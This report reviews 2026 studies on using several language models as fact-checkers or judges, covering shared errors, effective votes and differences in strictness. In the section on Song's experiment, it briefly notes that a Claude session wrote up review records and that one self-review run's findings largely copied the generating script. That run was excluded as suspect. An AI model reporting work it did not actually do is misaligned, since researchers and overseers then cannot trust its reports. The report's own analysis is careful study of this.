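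Goel and colleagues also tested models in a role close to a checker's. Nine judge models marked other models' written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

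Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model as a judge and marked other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. Both results are reasons to avoid a checker that resembles the model it checks, and a shared family is one sign of resemblance.

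### Nine judges and two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied a task closer to checking a claim against a source. Given two sentences, the judge decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the one that 100 human annotators chose most often.

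The error correlation, averaged over all 36 pairs of judges, was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have errors with variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Two judges with that correlation are equivalent to 2 / 1.391, or 1.44, and the average over the actual pairs was 1.45. By this measure, the second judge adds a little less than half of what an independent one would.

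The correlation between two models depends a good deal on the pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.161, which gives 1.72 effective votes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.603, which gives 1.25. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second at 0.588. The two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, each had a correlation of about 0.44. Pairing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for diversity would therefore have worked less well here than pairing the two OpenAI models.

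All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all agree on a wrong label, so this error rate is a reason to be cautious about trusting unanimous labels.

But disagreement still helped identify errors. On the other 681 items, where at least one judge dissented, the majority label was right only 63.1% of the time, so these items contained about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. A person who reviewed them could have caught those errors, but would have had to read two-thirds of all the items. Two judges would flag fewer items and miss more errors.

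When the judges were asked to reason step by step, their average correlation rose to 0.456 and the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Reasoning before a verdict may well make a checker better on other tasks, but this result is a reason not to expect two such checkers to make different mistakes.

Kohli also found that the majority vote was hardly better than the best single judge on this dataset and worse on three others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a legal benchmark. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

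These results are stronger evidence against voting than against using disagreement to trigger human review. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of the Colombian questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%. A vote discards a correct answer that only one or two models give, but a person who reviews the disagreement may find that the minority was right. With 15 models, though, that person would have a great many disagreements to review.

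### When every model is wrong

On some questions, no model gives the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often this happens across up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Questions | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Hard programming problems | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
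| GPQA Diamond, science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond, science, free response | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

In the two science rows, Chen took 79 of the multiple-choice questions, each of which at least one model had answered correctly, and asked them again without the options. This time, ten of them got no correct answer from any model. With four options and dozens of models, some model will usually pick the right letter, if only by luck. Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, so it may overstate how easy it is to find a model that is right.

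The counts are small, and the mathematics figure may be too high. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% on MATH-500, which is oddly low for leading mid-2026 models on school competition problems. Chen acknowledges that the automatic grading is sensitive to how the software extracts answers from the text, so some of the 17 failures may be correct answers that it did not recognise.

Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often three or more fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, models A and B fail on the first question, A and C on the second, B and C on the third, and no model fails on the fourth. In another case, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on a different one of the remaining questions. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but all three models fail together only in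 the second.

Suppose three models each fail on two of four questions, and each pair fails together on one, so every pairwise correlation is 0. All three models can still fail together on one question or on none. With only two checkers, their error rates and their correlation determine how often both are wrong. Someone who adds a third checker has to measure how often all three fail together.

The evidence on GPT and Claude models in particular is thinner. Ding's finding that they share wrong answers comes from an exploratory check on 46 GPQA questions:

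| Claude model, compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain answer letters. The difference for Opus could still be luck. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. The errors that GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models were mostly confident. These results are evidence that the families share some confident errors, but 46 questions are too few to estimate reliably how many.

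### How much a different family helps

Three of the research groups compared error correlations within and across families.

| Study and test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mix of four benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from classifiers applied to the models' internal activations, while the others use the models' written answers. Still, in every row the correlation is lower between models from different families than between models from the same family. The drop is between 0.02 and 0.10, so most of the correlation remains.

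A second family therefore adds some independence, so the strongest version of this case, that family makes no difference, is wrong. But the difference between families is small compared with the variation among individual pairs of models, whose overlap in mistakes ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 in Kohli's panel. A user who can measure this overlap on a few hundred claims with known answers will learn more from it than from knowing who developed the models.

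### Why models err together

Nobody has established how much each possible cause contributes to shared mistakes. The most obvious one is shared training data. If many web pages and textbooks repeat an error, models from different developers may all learn it. Ding lists shared biases from training data and common misconceptions among the likely explanations. Outsiders can't easily test this, because developers rarely publish their training data.

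Training methods may matter too. Goel and colleagues found that the tendency for more accurate models to be more similar was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. In an analysis they call preliminary, they also looked at Mamba, which doesn't use the transformer architecture behind most language models, and concluded that a new architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

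In the theory from the 1980s, shared errors come from hard items, but in the measurements difficulty plays only a small role. Goel and colleagues found that similarity increased only slightly on harder questions. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. If difficulty explained the overlap, most of the correlation between judges' errors would have survived the shuffling, but it dropped from 0.391 to 0.060.

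Kohli's result is not enough reason to dismiss difficulty, because Kohli measured what people find hard. A claim about an obscure date may be easy for anyone with an encyclopaedia but hard for every model. In Eckhardt and Lee's sense, an item is hard if the programs tend to fail on it, whatever the reason. A misconception that all the families learned from the same web pages would make an item hard in this sense.

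Two checkers can also receive the same bad evidence. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions. All three gave the same wrong answer about a tenth more often when a standard search system supplied documents than when the models answered from memory. A shared source may improve each checker, but the same misleading passage could still mislead both.

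Some of the overlap may come from the multiple-choice format. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer over 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the question and left only the options, GPT-4o still chose some of them far more often than others. If other models favor the same options, they will share errors that have little to do with knowledge, and those errors would not occur when a model checks a single claim.

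### When the answer key is wrong

Critics of this evidence reasonably object that some of the answers counted as shared errors are correct or reasonable. If the answer key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, a researcher will count this as a shared mistake. Ambiguous questions have a similar effect, because the models may agree on a reasonable reading that differs from the one in the key.

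Some mistakes that models appear to share are due to faults in the test, and Bradley provides the clearest example. All 37 models in the study missed the same 160 questions on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000. The most striking agreement was on seven of these, where at least 36 of the models chose the same option marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such items exceptional and believes that most of the test's labels are correct.

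Faulty answer keys could also help explain why accurate models seem to share more errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and two models give the right answer to all 30. These questions make up 7.5% of each model's apparent errors if it has 400 answers marked wrong, and 30% if it has 100. So the better the models are, the more their apparent agreement on errors reflects the key. It isn't known how much of the trend found by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues comes from faulty keys.

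The objection is especially strong for Kohli's main dataset, which deliberately includes items that people disagree about. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. On 22 of these, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the label marked as correct, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's preferred label. Calling this a shared mistake by the models is at least debatable. Ding likewise warns that a minority of the GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, which could account for some of the six that all four models missed.

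Faulty and ambiguous labels don't fully explain the correlation, though. Kohli repeated the calculation on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and the nine judges still amounted to 2.67 effective votes. This implies an average correlation of about 0.30, down from 0.39, which would give two judges 1.54 effective votes instead of 1.44. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the labels don't depend on a vote among annotators, the correlation was 0.44.

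Labels can also hide shared errors. Kohli avoided a newer version of RewardBench because some of its labels come from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. If both models make the same mistake, their wrong answer becomes the label, and any judge that repeats it is marked correct.

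## The case that disagreement reflects strictness and not error

Two models can have the same information about a claim and still give different verdicts, because one applies a stricter standard. Both of the previous positions instead treat a disagreement as a sign that one model has information the other lacks. Suppose the teacher's handout also claims that the Suez Canal halved the voyage from London to Bombay. The canal shortened it by about 40%. One checker accepts "halved" as a fair description, and the other rejects it as an exaggeration. The claim goes on the teacher's list even though both models had the same information.

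If many disagreements reflect differences in strictness, reviewers will spend much of their time deciding how exact a claim has to be, while mistakes that both models miss still get through. There is good evidence that strictness causes many disagreements over exaggeration, rounding and graded labels such as "mostly true". There is much less evidence about disagreements over plain errors of fact, such as a wrong date.

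### Sensitivity and the cut-off

Signal detection theory treats a checker's ability to tell true claims from false ones as separate from how much evidence it demands. Psychologists have long used the theory to study how people make uncertain judgements. It assumes that the checker scores each claim on the evidence that it is true, and accepts the claim if the score is above a cut-off. True claims tend to score higher than false ones, but the two groups' scores overlap.

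Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages, so a higher c means a stricter checker. We can estimate both from H, the share of true claims that the checker accepts, and F, the share of false claims that it accepts:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

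c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, with z(0.50) equal to 0, z(0.84) about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. A checker that accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If a checker accepts true and false claims at the same rate, its d′ is 0, however strict it is.

A single accuracy figure mixes a model's ability to tell cases apart with its strictness. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that had to decide whether a request needed an outside tool. Their accuracy, averaged over requests that needed the tool and requests that didn't, was almost the same, at 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most requests, including many that didn't need it. Because the models made opposite mistakes,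 they would often have disagreed.

### Two cut-offs on the same evidence

In an invented example, two checkers give each claim the same score. The scores follow bell curves with a spread of 1, centred on +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones. The permissive checker accepts every claim that scores above −0.5, and the strict checker accepts only those above +0.5. A disagreement trigger would therefore flag only the claims that score between these two thresholds.

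| Claims | Permissive checker accepts | Strict checker accepts | They disagree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 93.3% | 69.1% | 24.2% |
| False | 30.9% | 6.7% | 24.2% |

Both checkers have a d′ of 2, and their values of c are −0.5 and +0.5. They disagree about exactly the claims that score between the two cut-offs. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, the trigger flags about 242 claims, of which about 24 are false. That is 10%, the same as the share of false claims overall, so the reviewer would find about as many by picking 242 claims at random.

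A single model could produce the same list if the user had it score each claim and flagged those that score between −0.5 and +0.5. Running the second model therefore costs more without adding any information.

Coverage is zero in this example. Every false claim the strict checker accepts scores above +0.5, so the permissive checker accepts it too. Yet the correlation between the two checkers' errors on false claims is only 0.40, so two checkers with identical knowledge can look fairly independent by that measure.

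A low yield doesn't prove that strictness is the cause. Suppose instead that both checkers use a cut-off of 0 and their scores vary independently. They then disagree on 26.7% of true claims and 26.7% of false ones, and the yield is again 10%. But each checker rejects 84% of the false claims that the other accepts, so the second checker is very useful.

A user can tell these situations apart without knowing any of the right answers by counting how many of the disputed claims each checker rejects. If the checkers differ only in strictness, the stricter one rejects all of them. If they are equally strict and equally sensitive but have separate evidence, each rejects about half. A lopsided count suggests a difference in strictness, although it could also occur if one checker is much more sensitive and the batch has many false claims.

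The formulas assume that scores for true and false claims are equally spread, which may not hold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small models on factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the score. The spreads for right and wrong answers differed in all 42 conditions. Suppose true claims in the example had twice the spread of false ones. The formula would then give a d′ of 1.25 for the permissive checker and 1.75 for the strict one, although both use the same scores. A modest difference in measured sensitivity may therefore partly reflect a difference in strictness.

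### Five systems and five labels

Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* (version 1.1, updated July 2026) is the widest recent comparison of leading models on real claims. Lenz runs a fact-checking service, so it has some interest in showing that a single model is not enough. It asked five systems with web search to label each of 1,000 recent claims from its users as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false. All five gave a usable verdict on 997 claims.

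The systems disagreed on 63% of the claims, but in almost two-thirds of these cases their verdicts were only one step apart, such as "true" and "mostly true". On 23% of all claims, at least two verdicts were two or more steps apart, and on 3% one system answered "true" and another "false".

The systems used the labels very differently. The last two columns of the table add neighbouring labels together.

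| System | True | Mostly true | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 51% | 20% | 71% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41% | 26% | 67% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with search | 60% | 7% | 67% | 28% |
| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity) | 32% | 28% | 60% | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 59% | 14% | 73% | 25% |

Gemini chose "true" almost twice as often as Sonar, but the gap shrinks from 28 percentage points to 7 when "true" and "mostly true" are combined. Sonar also chose "false" less often (11% against 23%) and "mostly false" more often (16% against 5%), so it tended to avoid both ends of the scale and wasn't simply stricter. These totals don't show whether both systems rated the same claims as true or mostly true, but they suggest that much of the disagreement is between adjacent labels.

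The label definitions leave room for systems to differ in strictness without either being wrong. The prompt defined "mostly true" as largely accurate with minor caveats or omissions, and "mixed" as having both accurate and inaccurate elements. A claim with one small mistake could reasonably get either label. When at least three of the five systems chose "true", all five did so 54% of the time, compared with 5% for "mostly true". Lenz acknowledges that unclear boundaries between labels may explain part of this gap, and that claims with a definite answer may also be easier to judge. The first version of the study had four labels, including "misleading", and Lenz warns that its figures can't be compared with the new ones.

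Lenz argues that its results establish a minimum amount of error, since at most one label per claim can be best. That is true only if the boundaries between labels are clear enough to make one label best. The study has no correct answers to compare the labels with, so it can't show which system was right, or whether any was.

Some of the widest splits look like differences in interpretation. On the claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world", Gemini answered "true", Claude and Grok "mostly true", and GPT and Sonar "false". The answer depends partly on whether "illegal" requires a criminal law against slavery or only the absence of a legal right to own people. But the systems also split over which video format a television series was produced in, and strictness is unlikely to explain that disagreement.

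Other causes also contribute to the disagreement. Each system did its own web search, so two systems may have read different pages. Lenz ran each claim only once per system, and some verdicts would probably change on a second run. Lenz didn't let the systems abstain, because models differ in how readily they decline to judge.

### Comparisons with human labels

To find out whether a strict checker is catching errors or rejecting acceptable claims, someone has to label the claims. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, labeled a sample of claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three checkers received the same instructions and the same text about each video, including a transcript, and judged whether the text supported the claim.

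Across 11,943 claims, GPT-5.2 rejected two to three times as many as either of the other two checkers, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. It rejected 12% to 19% of claims, depending on the subject, while the other two each rejected roughly 4% to 6%. At least 60% of GPT-5.2's rejections were for exaggerating what the video supported. The other two mostly rejected claims for adding specific details that the text didn't contain.

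Two people then labelled separate samples of about 100 claims each. In one sample, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the person accepted. The researchers attribute these rejections to the model applying the overstatement rule to borderline cases. In the other sample, the person accepted 55 claims and rejected 46. GPT-5.2 rejected 5 of the 55 and accepted 1 of the 46, while Grok rejected 3 and accepted 7.

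By the formulas above, GPT-5.2 had a d′ of 3.4 and a c of +0.34 in this second sample, while Grok had a d′ of 2.6 and a c of −0.29. So GPT-5.2 was stricter, but it may also have been better at telling the claims apart. The difference in d′ depends on only a few claims, and the researchers chose the sample to balance Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, so neither estimate is precise.

People also differ in strictness. When both annotators labelled the same 49 claims, they agreed on 88%. The distinctions can be fine. In one video from the study, the speaker explained that a nail disorder most often affects the thumbnails and becomes less frequent with each finger, but Gemini's claim described it as becoming less severe. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected the claim, and Grok accepted it. A doctor would want the error corrected, but many other readers might not care.

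Rounding caused a similar problem in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a Qwen3 model write about 104,000 claims from economic statistics, then asked the same model and Llama 3.3 whether the data supported each claim. Llama at first rejected claims that involved any rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow it.

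In the final run, one model answered "true" and the other "false" on 5,258 claims. Qwen3 answered "false" on 89% of these, the kind of lopsided split we would expect if one model were stricter than the other. Devasier and colleagues found that most of Qwen3's "false" verdicts came from small rounding differences, which they had deliberately allowed when generating the claims. A person reviewing these disagreements would have found very few claims worth correcting.

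### Strict and permissive judges of computer tasks

The largest comparison of strictness with human labels concerns computer tasks rather than factual claims. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, collected 1,019 records of AI agents attempting tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. Then 27 models judged the same records.

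The table shows four of these judges. The acceptance rates come from the study, and we can calculate d′ and c from them.

| Judge | Accepts successful attempts | Accepts failed attempts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 12.1% | 2.29 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 2.35 | −0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 12.8% | 2.01 | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 19.7% | 2.81 | −0.55 |

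GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o (87.4% against 81.0%), but their sensitivity was nearly the same, so almost all of the difference came from GPT-4o being more permissive. The two Claude models also differ greatly in strictness. A user who pairs a GPT model with a Claude model therefore can't tell from the families alone which will be stricter.

Sun and colleagues also made a set of the 284 hardest records, of which 70% were failures. On these, GPT-5 accepted 43.0% of the successes and 35.4% of the failures, while GPT-4o accepted 90.7% and 82.8%. The two judges therefore disagreed on at least 47.7% of the successes and 47.4% of the failures, which is very close to the pattern in the invented example. If these were their only disagreements, a disputed record would have been no more likely to be a failure than any other record in the set.

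Two permissive judges will often accept the same failed attempt, so a disagreement trigger will not flag it. Accepting an unfinished task was the most common mistake for each of the 27 judges and made up two-thirds of all errors.

Some disagreement is noise. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same records, with some randomness in its word choice, 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed. So two models will sometimes disagree even if they have the same knowledge and strictness.

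### Strictness changes with the prompt and the task

Strictness varies between models in a family, as the judges above show, and within a single model. This makes it harder to correct. If it were a fixed trait of each family, someone could establish once that GPT models are strict and allow for it from then on.

Instructions strongly affect a model's verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged safety cases under a strict set of rules and then under a more lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model, and nearly all the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". This is not a fault, because the models were responding to the rules as intended. Two checkers may therefore disagree only because their instructions are worded differently.

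Earlier messages in the conversation can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three open models to look for errors in solutions to maths problems. In some runs, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution, but the wording of the current task was the same with or without that exchange.

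Compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length, the earlier repair reduced false rejections of correct solutions by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all three models and all five wordings of the task. The researchers found no detectable change in d′, the measure of how well a model tells correct solutions from incorrect ones, but their test was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in c, the measure of strictness. They left two Gemma models out of the main results because these barely responded to direct instructions to be strict or lenient. Strictness therefore seems to shift more easily in some models than in others.

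More detail about how someone reached an answer can make a checker stricter. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on checking restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. It kept the recommendation and reviews the same but varied how elaborately an assistant's reasons for choosing the restaurant were described. One Qwen model rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when there was no description and 96% with the most elaborate one. Across all five models, false rejections rose from 39% to 60%, while d′, a measure of how well they distinguished correct recommendations from incorrect ones, went from 2.4 to 2.7.

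Two Claude models changed much less, with increases of 8 and 11 points. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described also helped, reducing the Qwen model's figure from 96% to 65%. A fact-checking system could therefore create disagreements just by giving one checker the writer's explanation and the other only the claim.

A model's strictness can also depend on the task. Dong and colleagues measured how readily open models recommended an action, such as using a humidifier in a dry room, and compared this with the models' strictness on four other tests of when to act. On three of the four, the correlation was close to zero. Of two releases of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, one leaned toward recommending action and the other leaned against it. These tests all concerned decisions about acting. A model's strictness about factual claims may be more stable, but it would be unwise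 to assume so.

Some of this apparent strictness was a preference for the word "No". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether the action would be a mistake, three Qwen3.5 models and one GLM model still tended to answer "No", which now meant the action was a good idea. Users of true-or-false checkers can check for the same problem by asking whether a claim is true and then, in a new session, whether it is false.

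Strictness can also depend on whether the checker has evidence. Devasier and colleagues asked a smaller Qwen3 model to judge a mix of true and false statistical claims from memory. It answered "false" to 89% of them. It accepted 13% of the true claims and 9% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.2 and a c of +1.2. A checker like this would disagree with a permissive checker on most claims, and its rejections would carry almost no information about whether a claim is true.

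### Borderline claims are still worth finding

People who favour the disagreement trigger can reply that a strict and a permissive checker together identify borderline claims, and that those are reasonable claims for a person to read. The two-cut-off example supports this more than it first appears to. These are the results for 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false:

| Verdicts | Claims | False claims among them | Share false |
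|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 629 | 7 | 1% |
| They disagree | 242 | 24 | 10% |
| Both reject | 129 | 69 | 53% |

Disputed claims are no more likely to be false than claims in general, but they are about nine times as likely to be false as claims that both checkers accept. Publishing everything the permissive checker accepts would let 31 false claims through. A reviewer who read all 242 disputed claims could catch 24 of the 31, but would also have to read 218 true claims.

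There is some evidence that real disagreements are also more common in unclear cases. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, all four models changed their verdicts more often on ambiguous cases than on clear ones when the rules became more lenient, by 3 to 20 percentage points. In the study by Lenz, verdicts were two or more steps apart on 3% of the 451 claims where all five systems reported a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10, and on 54% of the 149 claims where at least one system reported 6 or less.

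This reply supports using disagreement to flag claims, but it doesn't show that a second family is needed. If the aim is to find borderline claims, a user could run one model twice, with a strict prompt and a lenient one, and flag claims whose verdict changes. A second family is worth the extra cost only if it also catches errors that the first model would accept under both prompts.

### Aligning the cut-offs before comparing

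Another reply is that the user can remove differences in strictness before comparing the verdicts. Each checker has to give a score, such as a probability from 0 to 100, instead of only "true" or "false". The user runs both checkers on claims with known answers and chooses a cut-off for each, so that both accept the same share of the false claims. After that, a disagreement is more likely to mean that the checkers have different evidence.

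In the invented example, alignment would move both cut-offs to the same point and remove all 242 flags. With the cut-off at 0, each checker would still accept 16 of the 100 false claims, and no flag would alert the reviewer to them. Alignment doesn't correct any errors in this example, but it shows that the second checker added no information.

The number of labelled examples can be fairly small. Dong and colleagues adjusted the strictness of five open models on five tests by changing the models' internal activations. Making every model readier to act reduced accuracy in 12 of the 25 model-test combinations. Accuracy fell in only one combination when they used fifty labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and size of the change.

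Users of commercial models usually can't change internal activations, so they would have to use the confidence that a model reports. Reported confidence can be too coarse. In the Lenz study, Gemini gave 69% of its answers a confidence of 10 out of 10, and no cut-off can separate claims with the same score. Reported confidence can also be almost the same for right and wrong answers. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the Qwen model that rejected so many correct recommendations reported an average confidence of 94.4 for those rejections and 94.9 when it correctly accepted a recommendation.

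Strictness varies with the prompt and the task, so the user would need labelled claims of the same kind as those to be checked, and would have to repeat the alignment after any change to the prompt or the model. This is probably worth the effort for someone who checks thousands of similar claims. A teacher with one handout would find it simpler to give both checkers the same instructions, state how much rounding or simplification is acceptable, and see whether nearly all the rejections come from one checker.

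## The case for one better checker or better evidence

Instead of paying for a second model family to reduce errors, a user could spend the same money on a stronger checker, another review by the same model in a new session, or better sources for the checker. People who favour these alternatives accept that a second model catches some mistakes, but they argue that the alternatives often catch more, and that experiments which seem to favour a second family usually changed something else at the same time.

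Fairly good evidence supports using a stronger checker or better sources, though most of it comes from small models. The evidence for using a new session of the same model is weak.

### Ten ways to review the same work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares these options most directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each item contained five planted errors, one from each of five categories, such as factual errors and internal contradictions, for a total of 150. Claude and three outside models then reviewed the items under ten conditions, with three reviews per item in each condition, for a total of 900 sessions.

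The conditions differed in which model reviewed the item, whether it worked in the conversation that had produced the item, and whether it saw the original request. Software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors. The F1 score combines the share of findings that match a planted error with the share of planted errors found.

| Reviewer | What it saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and item | 32.3% |
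| GPT-5.4 | Item only | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Item only | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session | Item only | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Item only | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and item | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and item | 24.0% |
| Claude, new session as a sub-agent | Request and item | 23.8% |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | The conversation and its first review | 21.7% |

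Song compared each condition with Claude given only the item in a new session. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that a second pass in the same conversation did worse. So no outside model reliably beat Claude in a new session, and using a new session didn't reliably beat ordinary self-review.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. A user who adds the cheapest model from another developer may therefore gain nothing from using a second family.

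An outside model also adds false alarms. Song attributes about 9% of the outside models' unmatched findings to gaps in the models' knowledge. In most of these, the model flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent. The 9% figure comes from a keyword search that nobody checked by hand.

### What the second review added

Single reviews don't show whether two models find different errors, so Song also counted the planted errors that at least one of two reviews found. Each reviewer in this comparison worked in a new session and saw only the item.

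| Reviews of each item | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more than two Claude reviews, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 22 points. Its advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only 4 points, with an interval from −2 to 10. That second comparison leaves out one item because a session failed, and its result is compatible with either no benefit from mixing or a fairly large one.

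Replacing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review changes the model family, but it may also bring in a better reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews together. Claude's three rounds of reviews were also very uneven, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, so at least one of the two Claude reviews in the comparison was much weaker than the GPT-5.4 review. Much of the 14-point gain could come from that difference in reviewer quality.

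To separate the effect of a reviewer's ability from the effect of its family, an experiment would need reviewers of equal ability from different families and reviewers of different ability from the same family. Song had only one model at each level of capability, and took those levels from the developers' marketing instead of measuring them. A single Claude model wrote all the items.

There is some sign that different models tended to notice different errors. Of the errors that either of two Claude sessions found, both found 52% on average, compared with 46% for a Claude and a GPT-5.4 session and 37% for Claude and Gemini Flash. But the overlap also falls when one reviewer finds fewer errors. The two reviewers in the mixed pair found 56 and 64 errors separately. If their findings had been independent, they would have found about 96 between them, but they found 85. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as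 a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Song repeated the comparison on ReaLMistake, an existing set of errors in models' answers, and found practically no difference between a mixed pair and two same-model reviews (0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2). The mixed pair found more errors in GPT-4's answers but also raised more false alarms, and it did less of both on Llama 2's answers. This pattern fits a difference in strictness between the reviewers. The models date from early 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

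In a small test closer to fact-checking, the reviewers looked for 43 errors in analyses of 12 news articles. Over three rounds, GPT-5.4 found 77% of them, Claude 56% and Gemini Flash 51%. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 86%, but that total combines three reviews from each, and the test doesn't show whether six reviews by GPT-5.4 alone would have found as many.

### Unverified records

Song's figures warrant more caution than their confidence intervals suggest. There is no raw output from the 360 Claude sessions, only files that another Claude session wrote up. In one run of self-review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so Song excluded that run. Song also excluded 14 sessions in which an outside model had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output.

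Excluding the suspect run weakens the case for a new session. With all 900 sessions, self-review scores 24.5%, and a new session seems to add about 4 points. Without that run, the gain is 1.5 points. The other 330 Claude records, including every Claude review in the comparison of pairs, remain unverified.

The software that matched findings to errors may also have missed some of Claude's correct findings, because it compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first round were in English. Finally, Song compared equal numbers of reviews, not equal spending, and recorded the amount of text processed only for the Gemini models, so the experiment can't show which pair finds the most errors for a given price.

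### A stronger checker

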